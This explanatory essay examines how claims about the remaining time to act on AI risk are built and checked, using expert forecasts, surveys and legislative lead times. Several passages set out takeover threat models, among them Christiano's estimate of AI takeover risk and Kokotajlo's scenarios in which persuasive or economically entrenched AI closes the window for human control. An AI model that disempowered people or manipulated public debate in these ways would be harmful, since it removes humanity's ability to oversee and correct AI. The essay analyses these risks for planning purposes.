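# How much time is left to act on AI risk: how deadline claims are made and checked

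## What a claim about the remaining time says

A deadline claim about artificial intelligence (AI) is a statement that people must act on its risks before a given date or within a given time. Researchers, company staff and campaigners make such claims to governments, employers and the public. Each claim assumes a window for action, the period in which people can still change how AI development turns out. The window ends at a point of no return. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a post in his newsletter on AI, Mowshowitz (2026) describes this as the point after which human decisions can, for practical purposes, no longer change what follows. He expects people to lose their ability to change the outcome gradually, but still finds it useful to speak of a point.

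Forecasters often try to predict when AI will reach two levels of capability, or milestones. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, though definitions vary by author. Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Reaching a milestone is a different event from passing the point of no return, and the two may be months or years apart.

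### Three warnings from autumn 2026

On 28 September 2026, twenty-two researchers published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what may follow if AI takes over the work of improving AI. It ends with the warning that "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close". An intelligence explosion here means an AI-driven acceleration that packs years of progress into months or less. The researchers include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern machine learning; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. All wrote in a personal capacity, as Stan (2026) noted in *The window for action may close*.

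Their case rests partly on figures from the companies. In March 2026, AI was finishing 1% of Anthropic's research and development work with no more than broad oversight from people; by August the share was 26%. The rest of the case is a feedback loop in which better AI does more of the research, which produces better AI. The loop could start with the labour of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI costs about as much to run as today's systems. That estimate divides the number of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) OpenAI can generate each day, on the order of ten trillion, by the roughly 500,000 a model uses on a task that would take a researcher one working day.

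Whether the loop accelerates or fades depends on a quantity that economists of innovation call the returns to research effort, r. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, because the growth in automated labour outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas as a field advances, and slows if r is below 1. Chan and colleagues take their values of r from an earlier analysis by Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates for three subfields of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9. With the averages of those estimates, each doubling in the quality of AI software takes about 76% as long as the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, so nine doublings take about 17 months, by which time progress is more than ten times faster than today.

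That calculation is less certain than its result suggests, because the 90% interval for r extends below 1 in two of the three subfields, and the arithmetic leaves out shortages of computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and training runs that can take three months or more. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reported that the group considers such an explosion far from certain. The 17 months also start only when AI has fully automated AI research, which the paper describes only as possibly "a few years" away. The paper gives no date for the explosion or for the closing of the window. Its only specific date, mid-2028, is a "tentative" extrapolation of when AI will complete research projects that would take a person months.

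Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned on 8 September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (Zeteo, *The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026). He said he had heard executives and senior researchers privately express a fear that they tone down for the press. He also cited the race between the two companies and the pace of the technology, writing that "progress is not slowing" (MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). According to Chivers's *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (2026), Coxon thinks Anthropic races because it believes it is the only responsible laboratory.

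Coxon's sentence is good evidence of what other people believe, but weaker evidence of what will happen by the end of the decade. The next day, Evan Hubinger, a colleague who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was right and put his own estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone at ">10% within the next decade" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). The two statements cover different periods, though readers could easily take them for the same claim. "The end of the decade" falls in 2029 or 2030, depending on how one counts decades, while "within the next decade" runs to September 2036. Ball's reply, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, is outright sceptical and treats the destruction of humanity by AI as a story that the industry itself has imposed.

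The shortest of the three periods comes from Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, used to lead AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute and recently joined OpenAI's board. Speaking as a private citizen in an interview that Patel published as *Paul Christiano* (2026) on 16 November, he described a "pretty severe risk even over the next 6-12 months", and confirmed that he meant AI taking over from humanity or disempowering it. He put that risk nearer to 10% than to 1% over the next year, and the chance that superintelligence arrives within a year if developers do not slow down at perhaps one in three. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano was moved by hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month, and by a study of Anthropic by the evaluator METR. Häggström (2026),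 in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, reports that Christiano stresses how uncertain the timing is.

### The parts of the claim

A complete deadline claim has five parts: an event, a probability, a date, a condition (usually "if nobody slows down") and the time that action needs, from the decision to its effect. Speakers seldom give all five. "Fewer than 100 weeks", a made-up but typical example, gives only the date. A hundred weeks is about 1.9 years, so a count that starts on 6 December 2026 ends on 5 November 2028. Someone who repeats the phrase unchanged on 1 March 2027 moves the end to 29 January 2029, perhaps without noticing. Counting in weeks also makes the figure look precise, although the forecasts behind such figures are usually uncertain by years.

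Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, gives an event and a probability but no date in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026): "about a 50% chance we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) comes close to a full claim. It suggests even odds of superintelligence by early 2028 if nobody intervenes, and concludes that in many of the cases where the leading company fails to make its systems safe in time, avoiding catastrophe requires a pause, or aggressive limits on the pace of development, within 6 to 12 months.

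| Speaker | Event | Probability | Date | Condition | Time that action needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | An intelligence explosion begins and the window closes | "May" | None | AI automates AI research | Years, for legal, institutional and physical safeguards |
| Coxon | AI kills everyone | "Could" | End of the decade | None | None |
| Christiano | AI takeover | About 10% | Within a year of November 2026 | None for the 10%; "significantly more" at full speed | Months, possibly 6 to 12, to fix laboratories' security |
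| Jurkovic | Superintelligence | 50% | Early 2028 | No slowdown | A pause must come within 6 to 12 months; no estimate of how long it takes to win one |
| Irving | Everyone dies | About 50% | None | None | None |
| "Fewer than 100 weeks" | None | None | 5 November 2028 | None | None |

Chan and colleagues leave out the date but give a reason to start early, since safeguards that take years would come too late if work on them began only once the dangerous capabilities existed. They also admit that nobody has yet precisely defined the onset of an intelligence explosion, so even the event they warn about is hard to recognise. Coxon omits the action, which is Forlini's main complaint against him in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (2026). According to Stanciuc, Coxon did argue that private companies should not take such a decision alone. That argument concerns who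 should decide, not what they should do or how long it would take.

Christiano wants laboratories to stop improving their training algorithms until they can prevent theft, because an adversary could otherwise steal the methods and race ahead while the laboratories slowed down for safety. He estimates that fixing security would take at least months, possibly 6 to 12, and he sees severe risk over the next 6 to 12 months. A company that began in November 2026 might therefore not finish before the danger arrives. The time to act can also end well before the milestone people are watching. Jurkovic's period for a pause, for example, ends in November 2027 at the latest, before the date by which he thinks superintelligence is as likely as not.

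A claim can also lose its time span or its conditions when others repeat it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, opens with a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can, but gives no date. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) applies the figure to a three-year span, on the condition that laboratories fail to take proactive steps. Anyone who compares that 50% with the 10% for one year, without the span and the condition, will think that Christiano contradicted himself.

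### A forecast as a spread over dates

A forecaster who gives a single date usually thinks a range of dates is possible. In an invented example, a forecaster has 100 counters, each worth one percentage point of probability, and lays them along a calendar according to when some milestone might arrive. Ten counters go on 2027, twenty on 2028, fourteen on 2029 and eight on 2030. Another twenty cover 2031 to 2035, and eighteen cover 2036 to 2050. The last ten stand for "later or never".

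The tallest pile is on 2028, which is the most likely year, or mode. The median, the date by which half the counters fall, is in 2030. It is later than the mode because the counters stretch far to the right. Forecasts about AI tend to have this shape because a milestone can arrive decades later than expected but only a little sooner. The 10th percentile, the date by which a tenth of the counters fall, is the end of 2027. An average can't be calculated because some of the counters have no date.

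A speaker could truthfully describe this one forecast as "possibly as soon as 2027", "most likely in 2028" or "even odds by 2030". In the headline of Croxton (2026), *'I was seriously wrong'*, experts say that superintelligent AI may arrive "as soon as next year". Such wording gives the early end of a range of dates, and a reader who takes it for the median will expect the event too soon. About 27 of the 100 counters lie before 5 November 2028, the cutoff for "fewer than 100 weeks", so the forecaster would be giving that claim roughly one chance in four.

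Forecasters assign very different probabilities to drastic change in the next few years. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, asked how likely it is that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, which begins eight weeks after the 100-week period ends. Ege Erdil said around 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, said above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation, a different event, is 2040. A person can consistently believe that something drastic may well happen within about two years and that full automation will more likely than not take more than a decade. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the gap between 20% and 50% matters less than it seems, because either probability is high enough to require a plan.

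A conditional forecast is a separate set of probabilities for a world in which some condition holds. Christiano's overall 10% combines at least two such worlds, one where developers take precautions that slow them down and one where they go at full speed and the risk is higher. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the two worlds are equally likely and that the risk is 2% in the cautious one and 18% in the other. The overall risk is then the average of the two, 10%. A warning that quotes the 18% applies only if developers ignore it and go at full speed. Someone who takes it as an unconditional forecast will overestimate the danger, and may later count a year without a takeover against the speaker even though developers did slow down.

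Some of those who warn most strongly refuse to name a date. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has a page titled *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* It answers that nobody knows, and that there is a strong chance nobody will know until it is too late for the international community to act, so people have to act while uncertain. Mowshowitz does give odds, but he similarly argues that a plan is bad if it assumes superintelligence will not come in 2027, and also bad if it fails when superintelligence takes longer. Neither position requires anyone to settle on a single date. A planner needs to know the chance that the event comes before a measure can take effect. In the invented forecast, a safeguard that takes two years, begun on 6 December 2026, would come too late for about 29 of the 100 counters.

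## Choosing the event, the probability and the time needed to act

To turn a forecast into a deadline, someone has to choose which event to count down to, decide how likely it can become before waiting is unacceptable, and estimate how long the planned action will take. Two people with the same forecast can set deadlines years apart if they differ on any of these.

### The event that ends the countdown

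Mowshowitz distinguishes six events that people may have in mind when they talk about the time left. They may mean the time until someone builds an AI system with particular capabilities, until AI has some effect in the physical world, or until the point of no return. They may also mean the time until AI has taken over AI research and people are in effect no longer involved, until AIs are visibly in charge, or until everyone is dead. He sees good reasons to care about each date and says that careful speakers make clear which one they mean.

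Capability alone has several levels, and the AI Futures Project forecasts two that are close together. AI reaches the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) level when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think SAR will more likely than not arrive in 2027, and they give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

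The time between two capabilities also depends on how fast AI improves in the meantime. In *AI 2027*, the group's 2025 scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, the same advance would last from late 2027 to mid-2029, and superintelligence would arrive about 18 months later than in the scenario.

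Mowshowitz's expectations for 2027 differ sharply by event. He puts the chance of a SAR that year somewhat below even. He calls it a realistic possibility, but unlikely, that humanity passes the point of no return in the same year. Quoting him on "2027" without naming the event leaves it unclear which estimate is meant.

The point of no return may also come before the milestones that forecasters usually track. Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that people trying to reduce AI risk should care about the day they lose the ability to reduce it much, which may come years before AI controls anything. He gives three examples. In the first, a developer holds a superhuman AI agent in isolation without knowing how to make it safe, while rivals are about to build and release their own. The outcome is then settled, even if the AIs need years to take over.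 In the second, weak AI systems spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition to slowing down becomes too strong to overcome. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but it makes public debate so partisan that no government can take the risk seriously.

In the last two examples, the window closes before AGI exists, so someone counting down to AGI would wrongly think there was time left. Kokotajlo gives no probabilities for these stories, so they show that the order of events can vary but not how large the gaps are likely to be. Political opposition can also weaken later, which makes it hard to tell whether that kind of window has closed for good.

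### How far institutions delay the effects

Physical and social effects may come long after the capability that makes them possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the pace of change in society will depend less on progress in capabilities than on how fast people and organisations can change. They still call advanced AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

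Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. A cure that an AI designs in 2027 might therefore not reach ordinary patients until the 2030s. People can shorten this delay or deliberately lengthen it. Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to ask whether drug testing could become faster, but they also grant that slowing the pace of change can give people more time to shape the technology's effects.

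Kapoor and colleagues' argument applies more to some of Mowshowitz's six events than to others. A countdown to a capability overstates the urgency of any harm that can happen only after many employers, regulators or customers have changed what they do. AI research inside a single company faces far fewer such obstacles, because the developer can use a new model the day it is ready. For that event, they rely on a separate claim, that AI performs much better on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones. In their first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading AI agents had produced. They plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models, which is necessary because a result about one generation of models goes out of date quickly.

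Slow institutions delay the response to AI as well as its effects. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) concludes from much the same observation that preparation is urgent. If technology advanced ten times as fast while people and institutions kept their old pace, decision-makers would be roughly like people who are awake for one hour and forty minutes a day. The Cuban missile crisis, sped up tenfold, would have lasted 31 hours. By the same arithmetic, in the 18 months a legislature needs to pass a law, technology would advance as much as it would have in 15 years at the old pace.

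Kapoor and colleagues value institutions as a source of stability, though they also want serious reforms. Whether that stability gives people more time to act depends on whether AI has to work through institutions to do damage. A company needs a regulator's approval to sell an AI doctor, but a superintelligence that could take what it wants would not need anyone's approval. Kapoor and colleagues reject the assumption that superintelligence would overcome every such obstacle, which they call technological determinism. They note that the AI industry's chief executives and some of its strongest critics share this assumption.

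### Ten per cent or even odds

If a forecast gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by December 2027 and a 50% chance by December 2030, most people would quote the later date, the median. Some advocates of a global pause argue that the 10% date is the proper deadline for a treaty against superintelligence. Planning around the median means accepting an even chance that the treaty comes too late, which they believe would end all life on Earth. They borrow an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who compared the arrival of superintelligence to that of an alien species. They say that if astronomers gave aliens a 10% chance of landing this year, governments would be doing far more than they now do about AI.

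Critics of this argument first object to the choice of event. The 10% comes from public forecasts of "AGI", and some of the questions behind those forecasts count AGI as having arrived once a single system passes a short list of tests, such as a school exam, a set of language puzzles, an old video game and a conversation in which judges try to tell it from a person. A developer could train a system for exactly those tests, and it would be no danger to anyone. Defenders reply that the rules require a single unified system, which would have to be general enough to do AI research too. The critics answer that one network trained on four tasks is also a single system. The critics' argument is stronger, because the case for urgency depends on AI that can improve AI, and none of the tests measures that. A more relevant test would be whether AI does AI research as well as the best company staff,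 but the point of no return might already have passed by the time anyone could confirm that it does.

The probability of catastrophe also differs from the probability of AGI. Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving this year, and catastrophe a 10% chance if it does, gives the two together a 1% chance. Suppose that in the invented forecast AGI leads promptly to catastrophe one time in five. The chance of catastrophe then reaches 10% when the chance of AGI reaches 50%, in December 2030, so the cautious planner's 10% date for catastrophe is the ordinary planner's median date for AGI. If AGI leads to catastrophe only one time in twenty, the chance of catastrophe can't exceed 5%, so it never reaches 10%.

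One critic rejects the forecasts altogether and puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2035 at much less than 1 in 10,000, partly because well-known forecasts rest on their makers' intuitions. If that is right, the 10% date is at least a decade away. But poor evidence is a reason to be unsure, and a probability that low requires near certainty that AGI won't arrive by then.

The right probability threshold depends on the cost of acting and the size of the loss, so neither 10% nor 50% is special. If a measure costs C and would reliably prevent a loss of L, it is worth its cost on average once the probability of the loss exceeds C/L. A loss ten times the cost gives a threshold of 10%, and a loss twice the cost gives 50%. If the measure works only half the time, the threshold doubles. Advocates of the 10% date are therefore making a claim about costs, even if they don't say so. If everyone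 alive would die, the loss is far more than ten times the cost, and the threshold would be 1% or less. Opponents can reply that C is also large for a long pause, which would delay cures among other things, and that the pause might fail.

The calculation also gives different deadlines for different measures. Drafting a treaty costs little, so a government could reasonably start while the danger is still improbable. Halting AI development costs far more, so it is justified only if the probability is higher or the potential loss is larger.

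### Subtracting the lead time

With a date and a lead time (the time that action needs), the deadline follows by subtraction:

> latest start = date at the chosen probability − lead time

Suppose a government needs 18 months to pass a law and apply it. To finish by the invented forecast's 10% date, December 2027, it had to start by June 2026, six months ago. To finish by the median date, December 2030, it can start as late as June 2029, two and a half years from now. Two campaigners using the same forecast and the same law could therefore disagree about whether the deadline has passed.

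The law can still be useful after the deadline has passed. A law begun in December 2026 would take effect in June 2028. If the probability of AGI rises evenly between the two dates in the forecast, it will be about 17% by then. Missing the 10% deadline by six months therefore raises the chance of being too late from 10% to 17%, and each further month of delay adds about one percentage point. These figures are more useful to a legislator than either date.

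Cryptographers have reasoned this way for longer. In *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, Mosca (2015) argued that organisations must replace vulnerable encryption before large quantum computers exist, and earlier still where data must stay secret for a long time. An eavesdropper can store a message today and decrypt it years later, so planners must subtract both the years of secrecy and the years needed to replace the encryption from the date they expect such a computer. If a capable quantum computer arrives in 2040, the replacement takes five years and the secrets must last ten, the work had to start by 2025.

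Switching to quantum-resistant encryption does take a long time. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that, eleven years after Mosca's paper, the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to speed up the switch. Officials saw no immediate threat, which is consistent with their advice because a long lead time can make a distant danger urgent.

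### How long laws and treaties take

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, in April 2021, and the final text appeared in July 2024. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, lists when each part of the law applies. The first bans applied in February 2025, the rules for general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPTs in August 2025, and most other provisions in August 2026. The last rules for high-risk systems will follow in August 2028. The lead time from the proposal is 46 months for the first bans and 88 months for the last rules.

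Part of the delay came after the law had passed. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies to write, by April 2025, technical standards that companies could follow to show that their high-risk systems comply. The bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, and published the first harmonised standard in October 2026. The missing standards were one reason legislators postponed the high-risk rules, so an estimate of the time needed to act that stopped at the vote would have been years too short.

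The EU can also move much faster. The Commission proposed an amendment to the Act in November 2025. Parliament approved it in June 2026, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The Council, which represents the member states, gave final approval later that month, according to EUbusiness's *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendment includes a ban on "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude images of people, and its new bans took effect on 2 December 2026, about a year after the proposal. However, few people publicly defend nudifier apps, so banning them was an easy case. Much of the amendment also simplified or postponed duties on companies, which probably made it easier to pass than new limits on a powerful industry would be.

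The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, took longer. The chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying ozone. Governments decided in 1981 to draft a convention. The Government of Canada's *Protecting the ozone layer* says early talks were very difficult because negotiators doubted both the science and the technology to address the problem. The 1985 convention covered research and monitoring. Limits on production came with the Protocol, which countries adopted on 16 September 1987 and which entered into force on 1 January 1989. The UN Environment Programme's *Ozone Timeline* dates the end of CFC production and use in all member countries to 2010, 36 years after the warning.

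Governments moved faster after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later they agreed to cut ozone-depleting chemicals. *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2025), from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), says that the discovery spurred them on and that the treaty would not have worked without substitutes for the chemicals. The treaty also gave developing countries ten extra years to meet each obligation. Using the two years from 1985 to 1987 as the lead time for an AI treaty assumes an equally clear warning sign, a draft already in progress and something to offer the countries that would lose most.

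Applied to the invented forecast, these lead times give very different latest starts:

| Measure | Time from start to effect | Latest start for the 10% date (December 2027) | Latest start for the median date (December 2030) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on nudifier apps | About 1 year | December 2026 | December 2029 |
| Invented law | 18 months | June 2026 | June 2029 |
| EU AI Act, first bans | 46 months | February 2024 | February 2027 |
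| EU AI Act, last high-risk rules | 88 months | August 2020 | August 2023 |
| Montreal Protocol, from the 1981 decision to entry into force | 7 to 8 years | About 2020 | About 2023 |

If a measure takes as long as the AI Act's first bans, even the later deadline, based on the median forecast, is about two months away. Assuming a lead time of 46 months instead of one year brings the deadline forward by almost three years, nearly as much as using the 10% date instead of the median. Yet people argue far more about forecasts than about how long their own proposals would take.

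A late measure can still help when the damage is reversible. The ozone hole formed before there was a treaty to protect the ozone layer, but IISD reports that, under current policies, the layer should return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over the Antarctic and by 2040 over most of the world. An AI takeover would not be reversible. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* identifies some measures that must come early for a different reason. For example, agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if people work on them before an intelligence explosion, so people can't leave them to later, more capable AI systems.

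### A window that may close on any day

The subtraction assumes that the chance to act stays the same until a date and then disappears, and "fewer than 100 weeks" gives the same impression. Taken literally, the phrase would mean that a government could wait up to 22 weeks before starting on a law that takes 18 months (about 78 weeks).

Suppose instead that the window has the same risk of closing each week it is open, and a 50% chance of closing within 100 weeks. The chance that it is still open after t weeks is then 2 to the power of −t/100. After 52 weeks that is about 70%, which leaves a 30% chance that the window closes in the first year, or 60% of the risk for the whole 100 weeks. The risk doesn't change at week 100, so a window that is still open then has even odds of lasting another 100 weeks.

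Assuming a constant risk is also a simplification. If the danger grows as AI improves, less of the total risk falls in the first year. The last column below shows the result if the weekly risk rises in proportion to the time elapsed and the total risk again reaches 50% at week 100.

| Weeks from now | Closed, if the window shuts on one day | Closed, if the risk is constant | Closed, if the risk rises steadily |
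|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0% | 30% | 17% |
| 78 | 0% | 42% | 34% |
| 100 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 100% | 75% | 94% |

A government that starts work today on a law that takes 18 months has a 42% chance of being too late if the risk is constant, and a 34% chance if the risk rises over time. Waiting 22 weeks raises both figures to 50%, so the delay adds 8 percentage points if the risk is constant and 16 if it rises.

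People may also lose their influence gradually. Kokotajlo allows that the loss could take several years and could already have begun. Others doubt that anyone could identify one event as the point where things went wrong. The constant-risk curve can also describe a gradual loss. If people's ability to change the outcome halves every 100 weeks, they lose 30% of it in the first year, and a law that takes effect in week 78 does 58% of the good it would do if it took effect today.

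The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, defends its refusal to name a date with two historical examples. The supplement to their book, *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, points out that when Leo Szilard, the physicist who first foresaw nuclear chain reactions, warned the US government about nuclear weapons in 1939, he could not have told it that the first bomb would be ready for testing in six years. It also notes that in 1903 the *New York Times* predicted that a flying machine was at least a million years away, about two months before the Wright brothers flew.

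Both examples are technologies that did arrive, and sooner than most people expected. Fusion power, which its supporters have expected for decades, would suggest the opposite about timing. But MIRI's conclusion that people must act while uncertain still holds, because it does not depend on the date being near. Under a constant risk of 50% per 100 weeks, each week of delay reduces the chance that a measure takes effect in time by about 0.7% of its current value, whether it is the first week or the hundredth.

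Rough odds still matter for deciding what to start. At that rate of risk, a measure that takes one year has a 70% chance of being in time, while a treaty that takes eight years has about a 6% chance. If the risk reaches 50% only after 20 years, the eight-year treaty has a 76% chance. A government that won't guess which rate is right can begin work today, but it can't tell whether to put its effort into the treaty or into something faster.

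## Getting a date from surveys and forecasting panels

Many of the dates in the public debate about AI come from surveys. The longest-running is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Grace and her colleagues calculate a date from thousands of partial answers, and the choices they make in the calculation affect the date a great deal. News reports tend to present the result as the year in which researchers expect machines to overtake people, but few respondents will have named that exact year.

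### From thousands of answers to one year

For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people. According to its *FAQ* on its methods, these were all the researchers it could contact who had published in six leading venues, five conferences and a journal. The invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people already worried about AI would not be especially likely to reply. AI Impacts also paid respondents, typically $50, and sent many reminders. 2,778 people answered, a response rate of 15%. The 2016 and 2022 surveys, which covered only two conferences, had 352 and 738 respondents.

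Survey respondents estimate when AI will reach various milestones, two of which produce the headlines. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It defines full automation of labour as the point at which machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both definitions exclude work for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and both concern whether machines could do the work, not whether employers have started using them.

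Both milestones cover plumbing and surgery as well as programming, so AI could take over AI research, the event that worries Chan and colleagues, well before reaching either one.

AI Impacts randomly assigns each respondent one of two kinds of question about when HLMI will arrive. Some respondents estimate how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Others estimate the chance of HLMI within 10 years, within 20 years and within a longer period. The second group tends to give answers that imply later dates, even though both kinds of question are about the same belief and the answers should match on average. Nobody knows which kind comes closer to what researchers think, so AI Impacts uses both and pools the results.

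Each person's answers give three points on a graph of probability against time. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to these points. The fit can produce a date that the respondent never considered. Suppose someone gives HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years, 20% within 20 and 35% within 40. The closest gamma curve reaches 50% after about 65 years. A log-normal curve, another common choice, fits the three answers just as well but takes more than 70 years to reach 50%.

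The last step is to average everyone's curves year by year. The headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%. In an invented example, three researchers have even-odds dates 5, 20 and 100 years away, and each expects a constant risk from year to year. The average of their curves reaches 10% after about 22 months, and three quarters of that 10% comes from the researcher with the shortest timeline. The average takes 175 years to reach 90%, almost entirely because of the researcher with the longest timeline. The middle researcher's curve reaches 10% after 3 years and 90% after 66 years.

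An average of "10% by 2027" may come mostly from a minority who expect the milestone very soon, while most respondents give it almost no chance by then. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the survey data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and stresses that both the curve-fitting and the averaging require judgement calls.

The 2016 survey shows how rough the raw answers can be. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median answers for full automation of labour were 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for 50% and 200 years for 90%. People who choose such round numbers, each double the one before, are probably expressing a general sense that it is far away. The averaged curve, which also includes people who gave probabilities rather than years, reached 50% after 122 years, a figure that looks more precise than the answers behind it.

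### The people who reply, and the people who don't

Only 15% of the people AI Impacts wrote to responded to Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024). One reader who commented on the survey suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI had not opened it and would have answered differently. Much of the public criticism is about the risk estimates, not the dates. For example, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* responded to headlines about a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

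Enthusiasts for the subject can't have produced the AI Impacts survey's median risk estimate of 5%, because respondents who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everyone else. The response rate is also respectable for a survey of this size. A review of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but it suggested that researchers who invite more than 20,000 people should expect about 10%. Another recent survey of AI researchers got 4%.

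There is less evidence about how non-response affects the dates, but it suggests that the published dates are slightly late. AI Impacts looked up details of many people who had not replied. Researchers whose first degree was from Asia were only 84% as likely to answer as the average person on the list, and those who did answer expected HLMI earlier. A sample that included them in proportion to their share of the list would have produced an earlier date. But AI Impacts could look up only facts such as where people had studied, not what they believed.

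Even if every AI researcher surveyed responded, that would not make them good forecasters. They know the technology, but most have no practice putting probabilities on events decades away, and they get no feedback on such forecasts until it is too late to learn from it. AI Impacts itself describes the answers as rough estimates. It points out that respondents disagree so widely that most must be far wrong, although their average could still be accurate.

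Researchers may also find the most relevant question the hardest. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it. But 10% skipped the question about how many years it will take until machines can do the job of an AI researcher, the highest rate for any question.

The choice of group can matter more than the details of the method. In October 2026, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues compared the expectations of staff at Anthropic, where the survey was done, with those of adults in the United States (*The AI expectations gap*). Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

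The staff see more of the technology, including models that the public can't use yet. But they also chose to work at a company whose business depends on rapid progress, and much of their work is programming, which AI does well. The 91% is the share of people who expect such a discovery, and some of them may think it only slightly more likely than not. A journalist could truthfully attribute the figure to "AI insiders", but it would be a mistake to report it as a 91% chance of such a discovery.

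### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report two pairs of dates from the 2023 survey. Someone looking for a deadline could quote any of the four:

| Milestone in the 2023 survey | Probability | Date | Years left at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task (HLMI) | 10% | 2027 | 1 |
| Machines can do every job (full automation of labour) | 10% | 2037 | 11 |
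| Machines can do every task (HLMI) | 50% | 2047 | 21 |
| Machines can do every job (full automation of labour) | 50% | 2116 | 90 |

A planner may have good reasons to use either the 10% date or the 50% date, so the gap between them is not a contradiction. The survey's date for jobs is 69 years later than its date for tasks, and that gap is much harder to defend. A job is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job as well. The date for jobs should therefore be no later than the date for tasks.

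Grace and colleagues could not say what causes the gap, but the two sets of questions differ in more than one word. Only the HLMI questions include an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, which would bring the HLMI date forward somewhat. People who receive the questions about jobs first consider particular occupations, including truck driver and surgeon, and have to think of one that will be among the last to be automated, so they have a difficult example in mind when they reach the question about all jobs. "Every task" probably brings to mind something vaguer, more like a list of test problems. Many people may also find it hard to picture a job without the trust and responsibility that go with it, even though they are told to ignore any advantage of being human.

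AI Impacts assigned each respondent at random to one of the two sets of questions, so a difference between the groups can't explain the 69-year gap. Most respondents probably had no settled date in mind, only a general impression of how hard the problem is, which they turned into a number when asked. Mowshowitz takes a similar view of the survey in *AI Impacts Survey*, calling it "a very large survey full of contradictions".

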